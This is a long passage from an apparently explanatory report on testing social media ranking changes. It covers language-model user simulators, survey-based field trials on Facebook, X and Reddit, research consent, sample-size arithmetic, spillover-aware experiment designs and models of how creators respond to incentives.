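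The largest simulated effect, which came from moving news near the top of the feed, has the least support. This change produced more than four times as much engagement as adding four posts, but 70% of engagement in the unmodified feed went to the first three of the 40 positions, and the top post did equally well whether or not it was news. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while the agents received the whole feed as one long prompt. Part of the effect may come from language models' bias towards certain positions, so Li and colleagues advise caution about its size and suggest separating a post's rank from its place in the prompt. They know of no comparable human study of moving news up or attributing it to celebrities.

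### Why agreement in direction is weak evidence

Li and colleagues' comparison has four matching signs, since adding two or four posts raised both the amount and the share of news engagement, as in the field study. If a simulator guessed directions by tossing a coin, it would get four independent signs right one time in 16:

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or about 6%

The four comparisons are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because they all depend on the same field study. The direction of the effect was also easy to predict, since people can hardly engage with news they never see.

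A simulator can predict the direction of effects much better than a coin flip without any information about people. If every real effect in the comparison is positive, a program that always predicts an increase gets every direction right. If 80% of the effects are positive, it still has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting four out of four right. Companies mostly test changes that they expect to raise engagement, so most of the effects in their records may well be positive. In Zhao and colleagues' test, all eight simulators predicted the right direction, including the untrained model that recovered 0.4% of the effect.

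Statistical significance inside a simulation is not very informative, because with thousands of agents even a tiny difference becomes significant. Li and colleagues found a statistically significant difference of 0.016 engagements per step between two interventions and dismissed it as negligible. Adding agents makes the estimate of what the simulator does more precise, but it doesn't make the simulated behaviour any closer to human behaviour.

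### Polarization and well-being

The comparisons with real experiments described above all concern engagement, except for the satisfaction score in the ContextSim deployment. None tested whether a simulator can predict how a ranking change affects polarization or well-being. Larooij and Törnberg's review includes a Twitter simulation that researchers compared with how real users' attitudes changed over time. That comparison checks whether the simulation matches a past debate, but it doesn't show whether the simulation can predict how the debate would have gone under another algorithm.

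Simulated agents may not hold realistic attitudes in the first place. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the age, income, religion and other traits of real Americans and had them answer questions from the World Values Survey. Across more than 70,000 pairs of respondents and questions, adding these traits did not clearly bring the answers closer to the real ones, and it often made them worse. The largest distortions occurred in a few questions and among under-represented groups. Both models were small and one was several years old, so current models may do better, but the result is still a reason for caution about simulators that build agents from demographic profiles.

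Simulated surveys may also overstate users' well-being. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators play customers dealing with an automated service agent. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and judgement, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and rated the service more favourably than people did. Simulated users might also be too tolerant of a distressing social media feed, although customer service is a very different setting.

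In an echo-chamber simulation by Ye and colleagues, measures of polarization shifted when the researchers changed how strongly similar agents clustered together or which agents had the most connections. So a forecast of polarization can depend on the network structure the programmer chose. Such forecasts could be checked against field experiments that measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other, particularly experiments that found no effect.

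### A workable procedure

Suppose the company from the earlier example wants to use a simulator to decide whether to raise the weight on comments from 2 to 5. It will accept a rise of at most half a percentage point in the share of users who leave the app angry. It should first collect past experiments that measured this outcome, including some that found no effect and some that found harm. These should be chosen by date or at random, because choosing them by result would favour a simulator that always predicts a change. A null result is useful only if it is precise enough to rule out a large effect. Unpublished experiments are best, since they cannot be in the language model's training data.

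The developers can tune the simulator on some of these experiments and test it on the rest. They should then compare its accuracy with that of simple alternatives, such as predicting no change, predicting the average past effect, or simulating agents that pick posts at random. If the simulator is not more accurate than these alternatives, the developers should not use it to decide whether to release the recommender system.

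Next, the company should vary the model, the prompt and the random choices in each run. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of small prompt changes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. They gave agents the same personality in different formats, such as a paragraph or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Small changes like these shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in one leading model. The change that caused this shift moved another model's rate by only 1 point. The company should report the full range of results and treat the simulator as uninformative if the range includes both a safe and an unsafe outcome.

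If the simulator passes, the company should register its predictions before the next live tests, in a dated record that the team cannot edit. Li and colleagues also recommend making predictions before running the human experiment. Each entry should give a direction, a size and a range. If the ranges are meant to be right 90% of the time, about 18 of 20 real effects should fall inside them. If far fewer do, the ranges are too narrow, and the company should widen them before using the simulator to screen changes.

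A simulator's record of accurate predictions applies only to the outcomes and kinds of change that the company has checked. Accurate predictions of clicks do not justify trusting its predictions of anger. The company also has to repeat the check when it replaces the language model, because one model may understate an effect that another exaggerates, as the small Qwen model and the GPT-6 models did with the same ranking change.

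## Running a live trial that measures social and political outcomes

An ordinary A/B test records what people do in the app, but not whether they come to dislike their political opponents or feel worse about their lives. To measure such effects, researchers have to survey people, usually once before the change and again afterwards. This makes a test more expensive and limits it to people who agree to take part. Surveys also produce the kind of evidence companies need to check simulators.

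### Adding surveys to an A/B test

Suppose the company in the earlier example wants to know whether raising the weight on comments from 2 to 5 would make users more hostile to the opposing political party. It first recruits people whose feeds the change could affect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day trial on X that accepted only users whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of the people screened. Screening makes an effect easier to detect, but the result applies only to people who see political posts.

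Participants who consent fill in a baseline survey, which can include the feeling thermometer and a well-being scale such as the WHO-5, which asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. The company then randomly assigns participants to the old or the new weight, and they answer the same questions again at the end of the trial. A final survey can miss short-lived reactions, so researchers may also place single questions in the feed, designed to look like posts.

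During the trial, the company logs the posts each person sees to check how much the feeds changed. In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, one version of the feed cut exposure to hostile political posts by 91%, and another raised it by 23%. Without this check, a finding of no effect could mean that the feeds had hardly changed.

Some participants ignore their assignment, for example by switching to another feed. The safest comparison still counts everyone in their assigned group, because people who switch may differ from those who don't. It gives the intention-to-treat effect. If 80% of the treatment group use the new feed and nobody in the control group does, an intention-to-treat effect of 0.08 SD implies an effect of 0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 0.10 SD on the people who used it.

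Dropout can reverse a result. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the new ranking raises the number who end up angry from 200 to 250. If 100 of those 250 quit before the final survey and nobody else does, the new ranking looks better than the old one, because only 150 of the 900 people left in its group are angry (17%, compared with 20%). Researchers compare how many people leave each group and who they are. They can also calculate how large or small the effect would be if the extra dropouts had all been at one extreme or the other.

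Before seeing any results, researchers register their outcomes, sample size and analysis, which lets readers see any later changes to the plan. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) registered ten main outcomes for the six-month trial in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They later disclosed that a software fault had ruined one measure of engagement and that they had merged two of the outcomes into one index.

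### Who runs the trial

Companies can test any part of their recommender on huge samples, but they rarely publish such trials in enough detail for others to repeat them. Partnerships with academics are rare and selective, as Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments*. Independent researchers can test only what they can change from outside the platform.

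| Type of trial | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run by the platform | Can test unreleased versions on all devices | The company decides what to ask and what to publish |
| Run with the platform | Similar access, with outside authors | The company can change the rest of the system during the trial |
| Browser extension | Can test rankings that the company would never try | Works only on computers, mostly with posts the platform has already selected |
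| Feed setting | Tests the platform's real algorithm without its cooperation | Limited to existing options, and compliance is largely self-reported |

A browser extension intercepts posts before they reach the participant's screen and sends their text to the researchers' server, which scores them and returns a new order. X sends about 35 posts at a time. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the method, reports that the process added about three seconds when a participant opened X. Only 1.9% of participants mentioned the delay. The control group's posts should go through the same process, so that both groups wait equally long.

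A browser extension can easily move posts down a feed, but adding new ones is harder because the extension can't access all the posts the platform could show. Researchers can take posts from other participants' feeds or collect them from public accounts. They cannot use an extension to change the feeds of an entire network of friends at once.

Researchers can also test a recommender on real users of open platforms such as Bluesky, which let outsiders supply their own feed algorithms. This does not require the company's permission, but people on a smaller network may react differently from those on Facebook or TikTok.

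### Consent

In January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of almost 690,000 users for a week. Some saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in 2014, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own posts, but the changes were about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

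Facebook did not ask these users whether they wanted to take part. The researchers treated agreement to the company's data policy as consent. After a public outcry, the journal's editors published an expression of concern that users had not given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

Defenders of such experiments reply that companies constantly change feeds without asking anyone, and that a test exposes fewer people than an untested launch. This is a good argument for testing a change that a company already plans to make, but a weaker one for an experiment that was designed to alter people's moods, gave them no way to decline, and did not screen out people with depression. The effect on people with depression could have been larger than the tiny average effect.

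Hancock also worked on the 2024 trial on X. This time, participants gave informed consent, could leave at any time and received $20 for finishing. The trial still deliberately showed some of them more hostile posts. The researchers argued that this added no risk because the posts were already on X. But the posts made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, which is a reason to keep such treatments short and to tell participants about the risk.

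Researchers can obtain consent without revealing the hypothesis. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience, 74% said they had noticed nothing.

Requiring consent makes the sample less representative. Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who would install an extension and keep it for a week. A company can at least compare its volunteers' logged behaviour with that of its other users. Not all researchers seek consent. *Outer Limits* (2026), a paper on experiments within Reddit's interface, cites a case from April 2025 in which moderators of the forum r/changemyview reported an unauthorised experiment with AI-generated comments.

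### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size and one survey at the end. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 95% level, it needs

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Detecting an effect of 0.12 SD requires about 1,100 people per group, while detecting one a quarter of that size, 0.03 SD, requires 16 times as many, about 17,400.

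Repeated surveys reduce these numbers. Someone who strongly disliked the other party in September will probably still dislike it in January, so a baseline survey lets researchers adjust for stable differences between people. If the correlation between two surveys is r, this adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². A second follow-up reduces the number further by averaging out passing moods. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8 between any two surveys.

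| Surveys | People per group for 0.03 SD | People per group for 0.12 SD |
|---|---|---|
| One at the end | 17,400 | 1,100 |
| One before and one after | 6,300 | 390 |
| One before and two after | 4,500 | 280 |

These figures count people who answer, so a trial that loses half its participants must recruit twice as many.

Researchers who test several rankings can also pool them and compare the combined group with the control group. Stray and colleagues assigned two sevenths of their participants to the control group and one seventh to each of five new rankings. The variance of a comparison is proportional to 1 ÷ (share treated) + 1 ÷ (share in control). For one ranking this is 7 + 3.5 = 10.5, and for all five together it is 1.4 + 3.5 = 4.9. The pooled comparison therefore needs less than half as many people for the same precision. However, it only estimates the average effect of the five rankings,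 which is little help to a company choosing one of them, and the average could look good even if one ranking were harmful.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics work with its own researchers to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic team and chose its 15 other members, but that Meta was closely involved in the questions and methods. According to Courthouse News, Meta funded the experiment on feed algorithms and provided 12 of the paper's co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication.

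In that experiment, Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed from late September to late December. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, including affective polarization, did not detectably change. Stray and colleagues recount that related experiments that removed reshares, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertising also found no effect on polarization.

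The control group's feed changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticised Guess and colleagues for not reporting these changes. Using another dataset from Meta, they estimated that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% in this period.

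Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut that number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1 ÷ 0.76), only 22% lower than in the chronological feed. On this estimate, the ordinary algorithm still showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference was about half as large. The estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the experiment did not coincide exactly with the emergency changes. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* adds that the public does not know when most of the changes took effect or what each one did.

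This criticism weakens the finding about exposure more than the finding about attitudes. The emergency changes reduced untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed, which widened the gap in such content between the groups and should have made any effect of it easier to detect. The changes may also have narrowed the gap in inflammatory posts and so hidden an effect of hostility. The experiment is good evidence that switching existing users to a chronological feed for three months had little effect on their attitudes, but poor evidence of how Facebook's ordinary ranking affects people.

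For a later paper from the same project, a team led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin took nearly 16,000 consenting users and, for three months, cleared half of their feeds of posts by sources that repeatedly spread falsehoods. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70% in the targeted feeds, but none of the ten outcomes changed on either platform. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, discusses the results in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

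However, the treatment was small. On Facebook, it removed about three of the 250 posts a person saw each day, from a feed that the emergency measures had already cleaned up. Exposure was also very uneven. Among the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups came from untrustworthy sources. The estimates for the heaviest consumers were less precise, so the trial could have missed an effect on the people with the most to gain from the change.

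### Reranking hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues targeted one kind of content instead of replacing the whole algorithm. They used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds.

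The trial ran in summer 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with their normal feed, participants spent a week in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added more of them. The table shows the change relative to the control group, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
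|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the trial | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey, so a trial with only a final survey would have missed them. The researchers equate the changes in warmth after the trial with roughly three years of the long-term rise in US polarization. This comparison describes the size of the change after one week, but not how long it would last.

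The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 2.1 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Based on a pilot with 70 people, the researchers expected a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees, but the margins of error they obtained imply a chance of only about 50%. When a trial is this likely to miss a real effect, its statistically significant estimates tend to be too large. Still, chance is unlikely to explain both results, because two separate experiments produced opposite effects in the predicted directions.

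The team found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but the trial was too small to reassure a company that rejects changes over tiny losses. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts averaged 1.49 visits a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group. This 2.6% drop could be due to chance, but it is more than a hundred times the smallest difference Instagram's engineers could detect in their tests.

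### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 US users, from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose two rankings themselves and three through a competition. Two of the five promoted "bridging" posts and comments, such as ones that showed compassion or reasoning, and one of these also demoted toxic material. A third inserted posts that challenged political stereotypes. A fourth, called "diverse approval", replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from reliable outlets of varied political leanings.

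| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Index of experiences (SD) | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Promote bridging, demote toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
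| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

An asterisk marks a result significant at the 95% level. The index of experiences falls when people report fewer meaningful connections and useful discoveries, or more content that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world.

On average, the new rankings reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. About half of the effect on polarization came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. If the 1.5-degree change splits the same way, people warmed to the other party by about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect in the shorter trial on X. The new rankings did not significantly affect well-being, news knowledge, empathy or support for political violence.

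The evidence for worse experiences is stronger than the evidence for less polarization. With ten outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The result for experiences meets that threshold, with a p-value of about 0.002, but the result for polarization does not, at about 0.02. Stray and colleagues suggest that experiences may have worsened because news can be upsetting and because the inserted posts may have displaced ones people valued. The ranking that demoted toxic posts reduced polarization about as much as the one that added news, without a clear decline in experiences, so a company would have good reason to test the demotion ranking first.

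We can't tell from the table which ranking reduces polarization most. With margins of error this large, a ranking with a true effect of 0.027 SD had about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance on its own. Two significant results out of five is about what we would expect if all five rankings had that same effect.

The rankings affected time spent differently on each platform. In the pooled comparison, time fell by 0.2 minutes a day on Reddit and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The gains on X are clear for two of the rankings, but the pooled figure may not represent all five. It is more than twice the average of the five separate estimates (0.13) and matches the figure for the two bridging rankings alone. The other pooled figures for time also match the figures for the bridging rankings almost exactly.

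Long trials lose many participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 53% of these answered a follow-up survey. Dropout was similar across the groups. Recruitment cost more than $400,000, and over 80% of that was spent on finding participants rather than paying them for surveys. By the final survey in January, participants had used the new rankings for about three to four months, so the trial gives better evidence of a lasting effect than a ten-day trial. But the extension changed feeds only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

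### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used X's existing option to switch between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. In summer 2023, they paid US users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who completed the trial, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed before it began and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

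Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 SD more conservative on policy and current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect (0.017 SD). This comparison had about three times as many people, so a reversal of 0.12 SD would almost certainly have shown up. Neither switch changed affective polarization or well-being.

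The comparison for switching on had about 600 people in each group, fewer than the 1,100 the simple formula requires. The researchers adjusted for characteristics recorded before the trial, such as party and age, which narrowed the margin of error by about a quarter.

Data on feeds and followed accounts suggest why the effects were asymmetrical. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and conservatives than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers reconstructed these people's chronological feeds and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off did not make people unfollow such accounts, and much of its influence therefore remained.

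The asymmetry could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to an algorithm from those who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to have similar ages, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. But they could not adjust for unrecorded traits such as a desire for control.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of those whose setting the researchers could check had done so. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who did not (22.7% versus 20.9%), but the main results held when the researchers allowed for this.

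### How the results fit together

Switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed did not detectably change affective polarization on Facebook or Instagram in 2020, or on X in 2023. The two browser-extension trials, which altered specific kinds of content, did change it. Meta's experiments with reshares, like-minded sources, political advertising and untrustworthy sources were also targeted, but none detectably changed polarization. The kind of content, the platform and the year may all matter. A chronological feed also changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it increased untrustworthy content but reduced incivility. A company that suspects a new ranking of promoting insults will learn more from a trial that varies the number of insults than from one that replaces the entire feed.

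A trial's findings also depend on which outcomes it measures. On X, opinions about current events shifted while polarization stayed the same. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are too settled to change in a few weeks. If they had asked only about those feelings, they would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect.

The findings from X may also explain the lack of effects in the Meta experiments. Facebook users had been exposed to its algorithm for years before the researchers switched it off, and it may already have influenced whom they followed. The X trial does not prove this, because the platforms, years and algorithms differed. But it does show that removing a feature is not a reliable way to measure the effect of introducing it.

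The company that wants to raise the weight on comments should therefore run the trial on people who have not yet had the higher weight, including new users who follow few accounts. It should record both what they see and which accounts they start to follow, because if the change leads people to follow quarrelsome accounts, restoring the old weight will not remove those accounts from their feeds. The company should also freeze other ranking changes during the trial, or log and publish any that an emergency makes unavoidable.

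In all of these trials, the researchers changed the feeds of scattered individuals while almost everyone around them kept the old version. Stray and colleagues expect polarization to fall more if a platform used such rankings for everyone, because creators would then have a reason to write less divisive posts, but their trial could not test this.

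## Designing for spillovers, creators and slow effects

Even a large, well-run A/B test can give a wrong estimate of a change's effects after full release, because by then everyone's friends have the change too, creators have had time to respond to it, and its novelty has worn off.

### Spillovers between users

Suppose giving everyone a new ranking would cut the share of angry posts in the average feed by 10 percentage points. Four of those points would come from the user's own ranking moving such posts down. The other six would come from the user's friends, who would write fewer angry posts because they see fewer.

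The company tests the ranking on a random half of its users. About half of each user's friends then have the ranking, whichever group the user is in, so friends' posts improve by 3 points in both groups.

| Group | Own ranking | Friends' posts | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ranking | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| Old ranking | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Difference | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The test measures a fall of 4 points instead of 10. Adding users only narrows the margin of error around 4. If friends' influence grows in proportion to the share of them who have the new ranking, the measured difference would stay at 4 points as the rollout grew from 3% to 90% of users. The company could instead compare the whole platform before and during the test, but a quiet month in politics would also reduce angry posts.

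Competition can make a test overstate an effect. Suppose 100 creators share 1,000 views equally, and the company boosts a random half so that each draws twice as many views as an unboosted creator. The boosted creators get 13.3 views each and the others 6.7, so the boost appears to double a creator's audience. If the company boosts all 100, each gets 10 views, as before. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which competition for a shared budget biased results by up to 230% of the effect.

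When a promotion has a fixed budget or a cap on exposure, the treatment can still affect the control group even if viewers are randomised. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) explains that views the promotion gets from treated viewers reduce the exposure available to the control group.

The two versions of a recommender can also affect each other through their training data. If the new version tries out unfamiliar videos and the old one learns from the resulting clicks, the old version improves and the difference between them shrinks. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "symbiosis bias". Separating the data removes the bias, but each version then has less data to learn from.

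### Randomising clusters or regions

In cluster randomisation, a company divides users into groups with many ties inside them and few between them, and gives everyone in a group the same version. In the example with angry posts, the measured effect becomes

measured fall = 4 + 6 × share of a user's friends in the same cluster

If 80% of friends are in the same cluster, the test shows a fall of 8.8 points, much closer to the true 10.

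Randomizing clusters instead of individuals makes estimates less precise, because people in a cluster resemble one another and react to the same events. With clusters of *m* people and a correlation of ρ between members' outcomes, the test needs about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many users to reach the same precision. For clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 11 times as many. A company can measure that many users when it logs the outcome automatically, but it can rarely survey that many.

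Facebook has built clusters from both its friendship network and geography. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes "mixed" experiments, which randomise some users individually and others by cluster. If the two estimates of a change's effect differ, spillovers probably matter. Facebook's team expected that many product changes would not need cluster randomisation, but it had seen engineers argue that their test results would have looked better if spillovers had been counted. A mixed experiment can check that claim.

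LinkedIn uses "ego clusters", each made up of one member and that member's connections. The company can change which version of the system the connections get and measure the effect on the central member. Overlaps between people's networks limit the number of usable clusters, but an improved method increased the sample fivefold, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026).

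Assigning whole regions to different versions of the recommender can keep friends, local publishers and local advertisers in the same test group. It also lets a company look for effects on a town's newspaper, which it cannot detect by assigning scattered users individually. But there are few regions, and one local scandal can distort the result.

### Switching a market back and forth

In a switchback test, the whole market alternates between the old and new versions, often in random order. Everyone has the same version at any moment, so friends and competitors are never split between groups. Shen and colleagues recommend this design when market conditions are stable over time.

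The method also requires effects to disappear quickly after each switch, which is more likely for prices than for social habits. If friends take a month to change how they post, switching the ranking every day leaves their posts about halfway between the two states. Friends' posts are then about 3 points less angry on both kinds of day, so the test again shows a fall of 4. Monthly switches would give friends more time to adjust, but a year would contain only twelve periods, and the news would differ between them. Even a month may be too short, since X's algorithm led people to follow accounts that they kept following after they switched it off.

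### Randomising creators as well as viewers

A company can measure a change that affects creators by assigning both creators and viewers to isolated groups. For example, one tenth of viewers see the new version with posts from one tenth of creators, while another tenth of viewers see the old version with posts from another tenth of creators. Creators in the new version's group then compete only with each other, as they would after release.

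Isolation also leaves each viewer with fewer posts to choose from. Shen and colleagues, who worked at Snap, measured how this affects engagement by giving every group the same algorithm and isolating only "exploration content", meaning new or little-known posts from accounts the viewer was not connected to. The table shows engagement with that content, compared with viewers who had access to 70% of creators.

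| Measure | 10% of creators | 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
| Views | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| Viewing time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Posts watched to the end | −19.0% | −41.8% |

Viewers partly compensated by spending 0.4% more time on established content, and losses across the whole feed were far smaller. But tests of support for new creators measure engagement with the kind of content that did worse.

Shen and colleagues explain the losses by the quality of the best available match. A viewer choosing from fewer posts is less likely to find an excellent one. If excellent matches are rare but very valuable, the loss is approximately

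loss = 1 − *p*^(1/α)

where *p* is the share of creators kept and α describes how rare the best matches are. For viewing time, the team estimated α at 14.9. Keeping the loss below 5% then requires 47% of creators and viewers in each group, which leaves room for only one test at a time. For posts watched to the end, α was 9.2, and each group would need 62%, which is impossible with two separate groups. Under this formula, a larger platform does not reduce the cost.

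Both groups in a real test suffer a similar loss, so the comparison between them remains roughly fair, but it is made on a platform with poorer content than the real one. The formula also predicted a 21.3% loss in viewing time for the smallest group, when the observed loss was 29.8%, so very small groups may do worse than planned.

This design is a poor fit for the example with angry posts, because keeping a random 10% of authors in a feed of friends' posts would remove about 90% of each person's friends from the feed. Cluster randomisation would keep more of those relationships intact.

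### Creators who respond to incentives

Creators in Shen and colleagues' smaller groups also posted less. Those in the 10% group received 32.1% less viewing time for their new content and submitted 2.4% fewer posts. In the 2% group the declines were 46.3% and 3.6%. Creators may eventually change what they make as well as how much.

A/B tests are poorly suited to predicting how creators will adapt. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* that creators are hard to randomise without restricting who can see their work, and that they often adapt only after a delay.

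Hron and colleagues model the response as an "exposure game". The recommender and users stay fixed, and each creator chooses content to win the largest possible share of users' attention. A user's chance of seeing a particular creator is

exposure = e^(score ÷ τ) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ τ) for all creators

The score measures how well the content matches the user's tastes. The temperature τ sets how closely exposure follows the scores. When τ is near zero, the item with the highest score gets almost all the exposure. A higher τ spreads exposure more widely, as when a recommender explores by showing some items at random to learn about them.

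Suppose four creators post on a platform where half the users want family posts and half want politics. A specialised post scores 1 with one group and 0 with the other, while a mixed post scores 0.71 with both. No post can score 1 with everyone because the model limits each item's overall strength. If all four creators make mixed posts, each gets 25% of the exposure. The table shows what happens if one of them switches to family posts.

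| Temperature | Exposure among family fans | Exposure among politics fans | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | Almost 0% | 43% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 22.5% |

Specialising increases a creator's exposure at a temperature of 0.1, which gives creators a reason to abandon mixed posts, but reduces it at a temperature of 1. If two creators specialised in each topic at a temperature of 1, one of them could raise its exposure from 25% to 27% by returning to mixed posts.

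Hron and colleagues' main result generalises this example. They proved that when the temperature is high enough, there is an approximate Nash equilibrium in which all creators make content for the average user. In such an equilibrium, no creator can gain much by changing alone. Too much exploration therefore discourages niche content in this model, although engineers often expect more exploration to help niche creators. With little exploration, creators specialise and defend their niches. Some games have no stable outcome in which each creator picks a single item, so creators could keep changing what they make.

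A company can use the model to audit incentives before deployment. The company trains the new recommender on existing data and adds simulated creators. A program repeatedly adjusts each creator's content to increase its exposure, until small changes no longer raise it. The company then examines what kind of content the recommender rewards.

Hron and colleagues tried this with 10 or 100 creators, using film data from MovieLens and music data from LastFM. At a temperature of 1, the creators converged on similar content on both datasets. On MovieLens, where 71% of users were men, recommenders that described each user with 50 numbers instead of three also favoured content aimed at men more strongly. On LastFM, the more detailed recommenders rewarded content typical of male artists. A company might choose such a model for its accuracy without noticing these incentives for creators.

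The model assumes that creators are equally skilled, know how the system works, control exactly how it represents their content and want only exposure. Real creators are also influenced by their principles, habits and employers. Hron and colleagues lacked the platform access needed to check the model's predictions against real behaviour, and they caution against treating those predictions as definitive.

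The audit is therefore better for finding incentives to investigate than for forecasting how much content will change. A company considering a higher weight on comments could run the audit with comment weights of 2 and 5 and check whether the higher weight rewards more hostile content. This would require a realistic model of which posts attract comments. The audit should test for responses like publishers' move towards divisive material after Facebook's 2018 change.

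Exposure games don't model how much effort creators put into their work. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (Nguyen, 2025) models a platform that shows new work to a test audience and promotes it if it meets a set standard. Creators decide what quality to aim for before they publish. In this model, extra effort is worthwhile only if it noticeably raises the chance of promotion, and guaranteeing early views is the most efficient way to encourage that effort. Giving unknown work more exposure could therefore raise its quality here, even though too much random exposure reduces variety in an exposure game.

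### Effects that fade, grow or reverse

Users may react to a change simply because it is new. A novelty effect is a strong early response that fades, while a primacy effect is an early response shaped by old habits. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test of a new screen that appeared the first time people opened an updated application, with about 300,000 users in each group. Page views fell significantly in the first week, but by the end of the third week the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero, so a one-week test would have exaggerated the harm.

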